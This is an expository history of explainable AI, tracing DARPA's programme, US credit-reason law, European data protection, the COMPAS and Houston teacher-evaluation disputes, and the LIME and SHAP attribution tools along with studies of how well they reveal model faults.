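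Many players at first badly misunderstood the AI. After a few failures, some called it terrible and were reluctant to use it again. Others thought it was scared of big enemies. Some understood a correct explanation but still rejected it, because no human would fail that way.

This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating, because the players put what they had learned to use. But the explanations came after practice and together with a guided tutorial, so practice or the tutorial may account for some of the improvement. The faults were also simple rules that the researchers had planted, and the Amidar case had shown that a real fault may have no such rule behind it. Druce and colleagues do not give the number of participants or the size of the improvement in this paper, and they refer readers elsewhere for the full results.

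*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), a separate StarCraft II study at the University of Melbourne, did report its numbers. In the study, 120 people watched an AI play, read explanations and predicted its next actions. The explanations linked each action to a goal. For example, the AI had not built barracks because it needed more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. These explanations worked better than two simpler kinds, but their effect on trust was again not significant.

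### How far DARPA was responsible

After 2016 the phrase became very common. In *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning*, an article for the French data protection authority, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) count more than 15,000 papers containing "Explainable AI" since 2016 in the research database Semantic Scholar. Researchers went through more than 18,000 papers for MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*. The two searches may have used different rules, so the larger figure is not a sign of growth. Neither source gives a matching count for the years before 2016, and AI research of every kind was expanding, so the totals show how large the field became but not how much of it was due to DARPA.

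The case for DARPA's influence is strongest for the field's name. Two of Word Spy's three examples from 2016 and 2017 use the programme's wording. DARPA is also one of the largest funders of academic research in the United States, and Berkouk and colleagues write that the first questions about explaining deep learning emerged mainly after its call for proposals.

Crediting DARPA with the research itself would be too generous. The readable pneumonia model dates from 2015, and so does one of the methods for explaining neural networks that Druce, Harradon and Tittle list as already available. Researchers were responding to the success of machine learning. In 2012 a neural network with 60 million parameters cut the best error rate in a leading image-recognition contest by about ten percentage points, and neural networks soon became the leading method for other tasks. More people were using models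 that nobody could read, and they would have wanted explanations even without DARPA's funding.

Law was another cause. The European Union adopted its data protection regulation in the spring of 2016, a few months before Gunning's briefing. Madumal and colleagues, working in Australia, attribute the calls for explainable AI to users' lack of trust and to proposed regulations, and do not list DARPA among the causes.

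The programme's researchers were well aware of the public debate. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for DARPA that Clancey co-wrote, cites twenty works to show how much attention explanation had received in the press and in technical writing. Eleven of them date from 2017. The review's reasons for studying explanation include managers' need to justify results to shareholders and regulators, and the use of secret algorithms on people in lending, hiring and prison sentencing. These concerns had not come from the Army's training game or from Gunning's analysts and drone operators.

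## Reasons owed to the people affected: credit law, data protection and public disputes, 1970–2019

The demand that institutions explain decisions about lending, hiring and punishment has its own history, and its first law is slightly older than MYCIN. In October 1970 the US Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, one title of the *Consumer Credit Protection Act*. It dealt with credit bureaus, which collect records of how people pay their debts and sell them to lenders. A lender who refused someone credit because of a bureau's report had to tell the applicant so and "supply the name and address of the consumer reporting agency making the report". The applicant could then ask the bureau what was in her file, but if it held ten entries, she might still not know which of them had led to the refusal.

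### The right to specific reasons

Congress closed this gap six years later with the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, which gave every applicant whom a lender turned down a right to a "statement of reasons". The statement was valid "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". The same right applied when a lender withdrew credit or changed its terms. Lenders could send the reasons with the refusal or tell applicants that they had sixty days to ask for them. A lender that broke the rules owed the applicant compensation for any loss and punitive damages of up to $10,000.

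The Senate report on the bill, which Judge Politz (1983) quotes in *Terry S. Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation*, gave several purposes for the statement. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Applicants learn what weakens their credit, such as a recent move or job change. If the lender relied on wrong information, they get "a chance to rectify the mistake".

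Critics in Congress objected to the cost of these letters. The White House's file on the bill, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, contains a reply from the federal consumer affairs office. The office expected the extra cost to be negligible because lenders already had to send notices under the 1970 act. It also thought the two laws would work better together, because people who knew why a lender had refused them could better judge whether their credit files were accurate.

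These arguments apply equally to a bank manager with a paper file and a computer. Congress knew that some lenders scored applicants statistically. It allowed lenders to use age in an "empirically derived" scoring system if the system was "demonstrably and statistically sound" and did not count an elderly applicant's age against them. But the duty to give reasons covered every lender, however it made its decisions.

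Terry Fischl's lawsuit tested how specific the reasons had to be. In September 1980 he applied to GMAC, General Motors' finance company, for $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW. GMAC's refusal letter gave one reason, "credit references are insufficient". In fact, a credit supervisor had decided that Fischl's credit history was too short and that he had never kept up monthly payments as large as those on the car. The credit bureau's report also contained mistakes, such as listing one of his two current jobs as a past one. Fischl could not have learned of these mistakes from the letter, which marked the section on outside information "disclosure inapplicable".

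The trial court ruled for GMAC because the company's phrase resembled one on a sample form from the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the detailed rules. The appeals court reversed the ruling in 1983. A GMAC employee had admitted at the trial that "many things" could come under the phrase. Politz concluded that Fischl could not use the phrase to improve his application, correct his record or guard against discrimination. One employee had judged the application and his superior had approved the decision, both without a scoring program.

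### From points to reasons

Many lenders used a scorecard, which gives an applicant points for each of several factors and compares the total with a pass mark. The Federal Reserve Board held these lenders to the same duty. The rules are known as Regulation B, and the current official commentary on them is *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency.

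The commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people whose totals were at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which the applicant scored furthest below that average become the reasons. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

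Suppose the bank in the refused-loan example has a pass mark of 200, and the woman who applied scored 158:

| Factor | Her points | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in present job | 10 | 31 | 21 | 34 | 24 |
| Debts relative to income | 22 | 38 | 16 | 39 | 17 |
| Payment record | 40 | 52 | 12 | 60 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 25 | 28 | 3 | 30 | 5 |
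| Age of automobile | 26 | 23 | −3 | 24 | −2 |
| Bank accounts | 35 | 30 | −5 | 33 | −2 |
| **Total** | **158** | **202** | **44** | **220** | **62** |

Using the first method, the bank would write that it refused the loan because of her time in her present job, her debts relative to her income, and her payment record. It could add length of residence, but three points are hardly enough to make that a principal reason, and the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

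With the second method, her payment record moves from third to second among the reasons. A bank that gave only two reasons would therefore tell her about her debts under the first method and about her payment record under the second. Neither answer is wrong, because a shortfall can only be measured against a particular group of people.

A scorecard only adds points, so the six differences add up exactly to the gap between her total and the group's average. The letter therefore describes the calculation accurately, but it does not show her how to get the loan. If she had scored the first group's average for time in her job, her total would have been 179, still too low to pass. Matching the group on debts as well would have brought her to 195. She would have passed, with 207, only if she had matched it on all three factors.

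The bank also does not have to explain why a factor matters, or even say in which direction. It may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The bank would have had to disclose the age of her car if that had been a principal reason, even if she could not see what it had to do with repaying a loan. She would then be much like a student reading MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

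The commentary is much stricter about fidelity. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a lender cannot replace the real reason with one that sounds more sensible. Moore and Paris put the same requirement first on their 1991 list for expert systems.

### The logic involved

France approached the subject through data protection. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, SAFARI, to link the files that different departments held on each citizen. The scandal led France to adopt a law on computing and civil liberties in January 1978. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), an early version of the bill, opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen.

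Article 3 of the text that the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, later adopted gives everyone the right "de connaître et de contester" (to know and to contest) the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results are used against them. Under Article 2, a court may not base a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. A government office or a company may use such a profile, but not as the only basis for its decision.

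This was broader than the American law because it applied beyond credit and included a right to contest the reasoning as well as to know it. But unlike the American law, it covered only automated processing, so Fischl could not have used it against GMAC's credit supervisor.

The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended a similar right to all member states. Under Article 12, people could obtain from whoever controlled their data "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing of data concerning" them. Member states had to guarantee this right at least for the decisions described in Article 15, which were fully automated, had legal or other significant effects, and evaluated things such as a person's creditworthiness or performance at work.

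When the European Commission presented a revised draft of the directive in 1992, it said such decisions worried it because a result from increasingly sophisticated software, "and even expert systems", can look so objective that the person responsible gives it too much weight. This was an early but passing point of contact between the legal tradition and AI. The builders of expert systems had the opposite worry, that doctors would ignore the software.

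The directive did not define "logic", and its preamble allowed companies to protect trade secrets as long as they did not refuse people all information. People could still learn very little. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided the case of a woman who had failed to get finance for a car and wanted to know how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated her score. The court ruled that she could find out which of her data had gone into the score, but not how SCHUFA weighted them or whom it had compared her with. An American lender using the scorecard above would also have kept its weights secret, but would have had to name the factors that counted most against her.

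### Algorithmic accountability

For a long time, these laws had little connection with research on explanation. Statisticians developed credit scores, while AI researchers were trying to satisfy the users of their own programs. The connection grew in the 2010s, when journalists and legal scholars began to treat software as a form of power that the public should be able to question.

In *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, published at Columbia University in 2014, Nicholas Diakopoulos, a computer scientist who studied journalism, described how reporters could investigate a program without its owner's help by feeding it different inputs and comparing the results. In one of his examples, the *Wall Street Journal* simulated visits to the website of Staples, an office-supplies chain, from different parts of the United States. The newspaper found that the site often showed higher prices to people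 who lived further from a competitor's shop.

Craven and Shavlik had used the same basic technique in TREPAN, but on a network in their own laboratory, which they could query as often as they liked. Reporters worked from outside, on systems whose owners had not invited them, and wrote their explanations for the public.

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale examined companies that score people's reputations, rank search results and run financial markets. He argued that these companies collect more and more information about people while using trade secrecy, confidentiality agreements and deliberate complexity to hide how they use it. Many of the black boxes he described were opaque only because someone had decided to keep them secret, unlike those of Peterson and other neural-network researchers, which were opaque even to their developers. Advances in explaining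 neural networks would not reveal how these secret systems worked.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, he denied involvement and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending by comparing their answers to questions and their criminal record with data on other people. It rated Loomis a high risk. The judge cited this rating and sentenced him to six years in prison.

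Loomis could see his scores and the answers they came from, but not how COMPAS had calculated the scores from those answers. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), argued that using COMPAS had violated his client's right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and asked for a new sentencing hearing. In a second brief, Rosenberg (2016) argued that the secrecy prevented a defendant from challenging the score's scientific validity. Loomis also objected that the program took gender into account.

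The Wisconsin Supreme Court heard *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* in April 2016 and ruled in July. Between those dates, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in a Florida county. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as higher risks nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

All the justices rejected Loomis's appeal. They found that the judge had independent grounds for the sentence and that Loomis had been able to check the accuracy of the answers in the report. But their opinion, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, allowed COMPAS only by "circumscribing its use". Judges may consider a score alongside other evidence, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

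The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now include a written list of the tool's limitations for judges. The listed limitations are that Northpointe's secrecy prevents anyone from disclosing how the scores are calculated, that nobody has tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that studies have raised concerns about race. The court therefore responded to the lack of an explanation by requiring that judges be warned about it.

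Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, but in her concurring opinion she called for a process that gives "the State, the defendant, and the public" a comprehensible explanation of the sentence. She had in mind an explanation from the judge, who is responsible for the sentence whatever the software recommends. She also objected to her colleagues' refusal to let Northpointe submit a brief, because most judges are generalists who need help with technical evidence.

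Northpointe's successor, equivant, presented the decision as an endorsement of its product in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, while Freeman, in the subtitle of *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016), accused the court of failing to protect due process. Loomis took the questions of secrecy, gender and race to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

Northpointe could have told Loomis much more without any new research on explainability. Its user guide describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of factors such as age and history of violence, but omits the weights. Because the score works like a credit scorecard, the company could have ranked the factors as a lender does. American law required such an explanation for a refused car loan but not for a risk score used in sentencing. Complexity was also a poor excuse for withholding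 one, since the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

### The Houston teachers

In 2011 Houston's school district licensed a program called EVAAS from the SAS Institute, a software company. According to Courthouse News, the program estimated a teacher's effect by comparing students' test results with the statewide average for their grade or course. The district used the scores to evaluate teachers, and those with low scores could lose their jobs. One teacher the system rated ineffective, Daniel Santos, had won awards for teaching sixth-grade students.

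Santos, the teachers' union and five other teachers sued the district in 2014. It was at least the third such lawsuit, after others in Tennessee and Florida (Sawchuk, 2014, *Houston Teachers Sue District Over 'Value Added'*). The formula and software were secret, and the teachers complained that they could neither defend themselves against a bad score nor learn how to improve it. They wanted the court to stop the district from using EVAAS to evaluate them (Southeast Texas Record, *Teachers sue Houston ISD over evaluation practices*). They did not ask it for an explanation of each score.

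In May 2017, a federal magistrate judge ruled on the district's request to end the case without a trial. He dismissed most of the teachers' claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable to have any rational use. But he let the due-process claim proceed, because teachers who might lose their jobs had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. Even their expert, who had limited access to the system, could not reproduce the scores.

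Mistakes were also very hard to correct. The district had told teachers it could not recalculate one person's score, because that meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district and might change everyone else's results. Ravitch (2017) reproduces the judge's comment on this "house-of-cards fragility" in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*. Credit applicants could use a statement of reasons to get an error corrected, but a Houston teacher who found an error could not expect a new score.

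The judge did not want to force SAS to give up its trade secrets. He reasoned that if a public employer could not use a secret algorithm fairly, it should stop using it for such decisions. The two sides settled that October, before trial, and Houston agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national organisation, said this ended the practice in the district because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

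Loomis and the Houston teachers made similar complaints, but the courts answered them differently. The Wisconsin court found it enough that Loomis could check the information that went into his score, while the Houston judge thought teachers also had to be able to check the calculation. One likely reason is that Loomis's judge had other grounds for the sentence, whereas a teacher could lose a job largely because of EVAAS. The Houston ruling is the weaker precedent because it came from a single trial-level judge before any trial, while the Wisconsin decision was the final judgement of the state's highest court.

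In both disputes, the people affected wanted to check whether a number was right before an institution used it against them. A fluent account of what the program had done would not have been enough. MYCIN's WHY command and DARPA's image explanations were not meant for this kind of checking.

### Explanation becomes a public principle

Machine-learning researchers were taking up these concerns while the two cases were in the courts. In 2014 some of them started the workshop series Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). Diakopoulos helped write its *Principles for Accountable Algorithms* in 2016, which brought his work on journalism into the AI field. Explainability was one of the five principles, along with responsibility, accuracy, auditability and fairness.

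The US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, followed with a statement in January 2017. In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which included "explicability" among its four basic principles. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues had used the word the year before to cover both how a system works and who is responsible for how it works. In May 2019 the OECD's member countries and several others adopted a recommendation on AI that included a principle of "transparency and explainability".

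These texts differ in who should receive an explanation and what it is for:

| Text | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAT/ML, 2016 | "end-users and other stakeholders" | To have decisions, and the data behind them, explained in non-technical terms |
| ACM, 2017 | None specified | To account for an algorithm's procedures and its specific decisions, especially in public policy |
| EU expert group, 2019 | "those directly and indirectly affected" | To make it possible to contest a decision |
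| OECD, 2019 | People affected by an AI system, and especially those it harms | To understand an outcome and, if it is adverse, to challenge it |

FAT/ML put users first and grouped everyone else as stakeholders. In the Loomis case, the user of COMPAS was the judge, so an explanation for end-users alone might never have reached the defendant. The EU group and the OECD focused on the people affected. The OECD wanted them to receive "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind a decision. This wording comes close to combining the American statement of reasons, which lists factors, with the "logic involved" of the 1995 directive.

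The ACM statement is vaguer about who should receive explanations but more careful about the limits of explanation. It only encourages institutions to produce explanations, and separately covers how people can question decisions and obtain redress. It also holds an institution responsible for decisions made by its algorithms even if nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms work. Under this standard, Houston's school district could not have used the complexity of EVAAS to avoid responsibility.

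The EU group made a similar allowance for black boxes. Decisions should be explainable "to the extent possible", and where they are not, an institution may need other safeguards, such as good records and outside audits. The group also wanted explanations to suit the expertise of the recipient, such as a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. None of the four principles on explanation singles out developers looking for faults, although the ACM has a separate principle on testing.

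All four texts were voluntary, including the OECD's recommendation, which governments endorsed but did not make legally binding. None of them gave a refused applicant grounds to sue, whereas the American credit law had done so since the 1970s. In Europe, enforceable rights came from the data protection regulation that replaced the 1995 directive in 2018.

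## Explanation tools for machine learning: who uses them and what they can prove, 2016–2026

While professional bodies and governments were writing these principles, developers gained software that could explain almost any model. The two best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, appeared in 2016 and 2017. Each explains a single prediction by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a word in a message or an entry on a loan form, contributed to it. Researchers call this feature attribution.

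### LIME and the wolf in the snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME imitates a model only near a single input, whereas TREPAN had tried to imitate a whole network with one decision tree. Near a single input, a much simpler imitation may be good enough.

Suppose a program sorts online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and someone wants to know why it put a particular post under atheism. LIME works as follows:

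1. It divides the post into parts that a person can understand, in this case words. For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, deleting a random selection of words from each (or greying out a random selection of patches).
3. It runs every copy through the model and records the probability that the model gives to "atheism".
4. It weights the copies, so that those most like the original count most.
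5. It fits a simple formula to the recorded answers. The formula adds up a score for each word still present, and uses only a few words, perhaps six or ten. Those words and their scores are the explanation.

For example, the model might give atheism a probability of 0.90 for the full post, 0.35 without the word "Posting", 0.85 without the word "moral", and 0.30 without either. The formula 0.30 + 0.55 (if "Posting" is present) + 0.05 (if "moral" is present) fits all four answers. The explanation is that the model relied almost entirely on "Posting". Real models seldom add up so neatly, so LIME looks for the formula with the smallest weighted error:

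$$\xi(x) = \underset{g}{\operatorname{argmin}} \left[ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g) \right]$$

Here *x* is the original post, *f* is the model and *g* is a candidate formula. Each *z* is an altered copy of the post, and *z′* lists which words it still contains. The squared term is the gap between the model's output and the formula's, and π is the weight for closeness to the original. The last term, Ω, penalises complicated formulas, in practice by ruling out any with more than the permitted number of words.

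Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on a well-known collection of newsgroup messages, and it sorted 94 per cent of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The test messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. On web pages about religion from elsewhere, a classifier trained on this collection was only 57.3 per cent accurate. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the newsgroup test, at 88.6 per cent, but better on the web pages, at 69.0 per cent. Most online workers with no training in machine learning could tell from the explanations which of the two would do better in the real world.

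In the better-known wolf experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on twenty photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. They had built in this fault deliberately to see whether people would notice it.

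The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that contributed to each prediction, and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

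| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students' trust in the classifier fell, which was the right result because the classifier was bad. In DARPA's Atari experiment, by contrast, explanations made people more accepting of brittle agents. But every student in the LIME experiment saw the explanations on a second look at the same ten pictures, and no comparison group looked twice without them, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Nearly half of the students had also thought of snow before they saw any explanations.

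LIME's inventors acknowledged that it has limits. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no selection of patches can explain the label. If the model behaves in a complicated way even close to the original input, no short sum will describe it well. And because LIME makes its altered copies at random, it may give different explanations of the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

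### SHAP, with two symptoms

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a method from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among players who contributed different amounts. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives an example with two symptoms. A model's average risk score for a disease is 20, but a patient with a fever and a cough scores 80, and the problem is how to divide the extra 60 points between the symptoms. Suppose the model gives 80 to people with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else, and that all four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The average score then depends on what is known about the patient:

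| Known about the patient | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Has a fever | 40 |
| Has a cough | 40 |
| Has both | 80 |

If the fever comes first, it raises the average from 20 to 40, and the cough then raises it from 40 to 80. If the cough comes first, it gets 20 points and the fever gets 40. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so the fever's score is ½ × (40 − 20) + ½ × (80 − 40) = 30, and the cough also gets 30. When researchers showed this model to 34 people and let them divide the 60 points, an equal split was the most common answer.

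Lundberg and Lee wanted such scores to have three properties. The scores must add up to the prediction, as 20 + 30 + 30 does here. A feature missing from the input must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score must not fall. If the model gave an extra 10 points to everyone with a cough, the fever's score would stay at 30 and the cough's would rise to 35. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the points has all three properties, and that LIME's scores do not always have them under its usual settings.

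Calculating SHAP values exactly requires an average for every combination of features. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so SHAP usually relies on approximations. One uses LIME's fitting procedure with different weights.

SHAP scores can be calculated exactly for a scorecard like the bank's in the refused-loan example. If the features are treated as independent, each feature's score is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average points in a comparison group. American lenders were already allowed to choose their reasons for refusing a loan this way, and they could choose the comparison group. The proof that there is only one correct division does not determine which group the bank should use.

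### Engineers first

In 2017 the psychologist Piers Howe and the computer scientists Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg warned that AI researchers were mostly building explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019), Rosenfeld and Richardson thought the first explanation systems were built with no user in mind except the designer and were best suited to debugging. This is unfair to MYCIN, whose builders were translating its rules into English for doctors by 1973, but the criticism is better supported for many later tools.

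The main evidence comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), for which Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so, from about twenty organisations, described how their organisations used the tools. Feature attribution was by far the most popular method, and Shapley values were its most common form.

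Machine-learning engineers mostly used the explanations themselves, to find out what a model had learned before releasing it. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of tools in use. Engineers received the explanations in five, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received them in one each. None of the explanations went to the person the model was evaluating.

One organisation supplied explanations of credit models to financial institutions. Risk analysts checked the SHAP scores before a model's release to make sure it used the features a person would. Loan officers could also see the scores. In a typical explanation, age accounted for 55 per cent of a decision. The institutions' customer support staff could have passed this on, but customers were not yet seeing the explanations. The organisation hoped they eventually would.

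Another organisation analysed video of people driving. Explanations of individual videos helped its engineers see that a model for detecting raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. But the engineers had no good way to combine explanations from 100 million frames. An insurance organisation wanted to explain prices to its customers by showing them which past drivers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was too slow, and it kept picking out the same few very unusual drivers, who had influenced every premium even though hardly any customers resembled them.

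The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. Some explanations took too long to compute, some might leak private data, and many did not match what experts in the subject believed. A mismatch may help an engineer find a fault, but a company has much less reason to show it to a customer.

The data scientists who did not yet have explanation tools wanted them for similar purposes, mainly debugging. They also mentioned customer complaints, present and future regulations, and the internal audits that financial firms must carry out on their models. Accountability was therefore one reason they wanted explanations, even where it had little effect on who received them.

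These were interviews, not a representative survey. Most of the organisations that used the tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry, and about half were academic or non-profit. Bhatt and colleagues define an "end user" as someone who receives a model's output or makes a decision based on it, so the term could refer to either the loan officer or the applicant. The finding that engineers were the main users is convincing for these organisations, but the interviews don't provide a percentage that applies to companies in general.

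*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies published over about five years, reports that practitioners have been adopting such toolkits in their daily work since 2023 and often use them to audit products. It cites a 2025 study by Habiba and colleagues, who found that practitioners increasingly adapt LIME and SHAP to show the features that matter most to their stakeholders. This is somewhat different from the earlier pattern, since engineers who tailor an explanation are preparing it for someone else. But the stakeholders may be managers or clients, so the finding is not yet evidence that more loan applicants are getting useful explanations.

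### Which faults the explanations revealed

If engineers were the main users, the tools should at least have helped them find faults in their models. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested more than a dozen methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on image classifiers with known faults. The methods produced feature attributions, shown as heat maps of the parts of a picture that counted most towards the classifier's output, and the researchers checked whether these revealed the faults.

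In one test, researchers pasted every bird in the training pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds so well that it was 97 per cent accurate on pictures with no animal in them. The heat maps correctly highlighted the background.

Heat maps were much less help with wrong labels. The researchers trained a classifier on data in which a tenth of the labels were wrong, and compared its heat maps for the mislabelled pictures with those from a classifier that had learned the right labels. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method. An engineer would have little chance of spotting the wrong labels from such a map.

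Another test replaced some of a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. This ruins a network, but one family of methods kept producing almost the same heat maps. The last test used pictures unlike any the model had been trained on. Some of the heat maps looked much like those from a suitable model, although the pixel rankings were very different.

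Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and heat maps made with one of three methods, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

| Fault | Did the heat maps reveal it? | How did participants respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the background | Yes | Uncertain; some still recommended the model |
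| Wrong labels in training | Not reliably | Rejected it, mainly because of its wrong predictions |
| Random weights | Not with one family of methods | Rejected it, mainly because of its wrong predictions |
| Unfamiliar kinds of input | Often not by eye | Rejected it, mainly because of its wrong predictions |

The participants did worst on the one fault that the heat maps showed clearly. Most noticed that the map did not highlight what they expected, but they did not firmly reject the model. They caught the other faults without needing an explanation, because they could see that the model was naming the wrong breeds. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may rely more on explanations when they cannot judge the answers themselves. But they would also find it harder to judge the explanations in those cases.

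The background test was also easier than real debugging because the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) removed this advantage in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer checking a network meant to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and nobody has told her about the tag.

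The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a misleading signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class of pictures. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other pictures changed its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time. Besides heat maps, they tested a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names, and another that finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

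The heat maps and the concept method could detect a tag or stripes when the researchers knew what the signal was, though they were worse at detecting blur. None of the methods could reliably show that anything was wrong when the signal was unknown. Heat maps also gave false alarms by highlighting a tag that the model did not use.

A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, gave a similar result. The researchers told one group about possible misleading signals and left the other to find them. No explanation method helped the uninformed group. Even in the informed group, only the concept method helped, and only with signals people could see.

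This makes the wolf experiment easier to interpret. The snow was visible in the pictures, and 12 of the 27 students already suspected it. LIME's explanations confirmed their guess and suggested it to other students who could easily recognise it. The pneumonia researchers had rejected their neural network because they feared it might have learned patterns that nobody had thought of, and the 2022 results suggest that these tools would not have reassured them.

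Whether explanation tools can detect unknown signals is not completely settled. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure, which allows comparison between all types of explanation tool, and argues that some of them may detect such signals. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), which was supported by the German credit agency SCHUFA, warned that tests of this kind might not carry over to real work. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study of people who apply explanation methods to text, evaluating the quality and effectiveness of an explanation was still one of the main difficulties.

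### When the explainer has something to gain

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their case against using these tools for accountability on a distinction between cooperative and adversarial contexts. Everyone in a cooperative context wants the most helpful explanation, as in debugging, scientific research and, to some extent, medicine, whereas the parties' interests conflict in an adversarial one. For example, a bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that she cannot challenge. If the explanation is misleading, she may never find out, while an engineer misled by a heat map loses some time and can try another method.

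Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision generally has no single true reason, only different summaries of what the model does near a particular input, and that these often disagree. A bank could therefore choose between conflicting explanations without lying. When the researchers applied four attribution methods to the same model's prediction, one gave the first feature a high score and another gave the ninth the highest. Each method measures something slightly different, and no mathematical test can establish which measure is the right one.

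The bank has several such choices:

- **The type of explanation.** Counterfactual explanations give even more room than attributions. On a standard dataset with twenty facts about each German credit applicant, a common type of model had more than a hundred different counterfactuals for every person.
- **The model.** On data about diabetes, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions. For a case where they agreed, SHAP still explained the two predictions differently.
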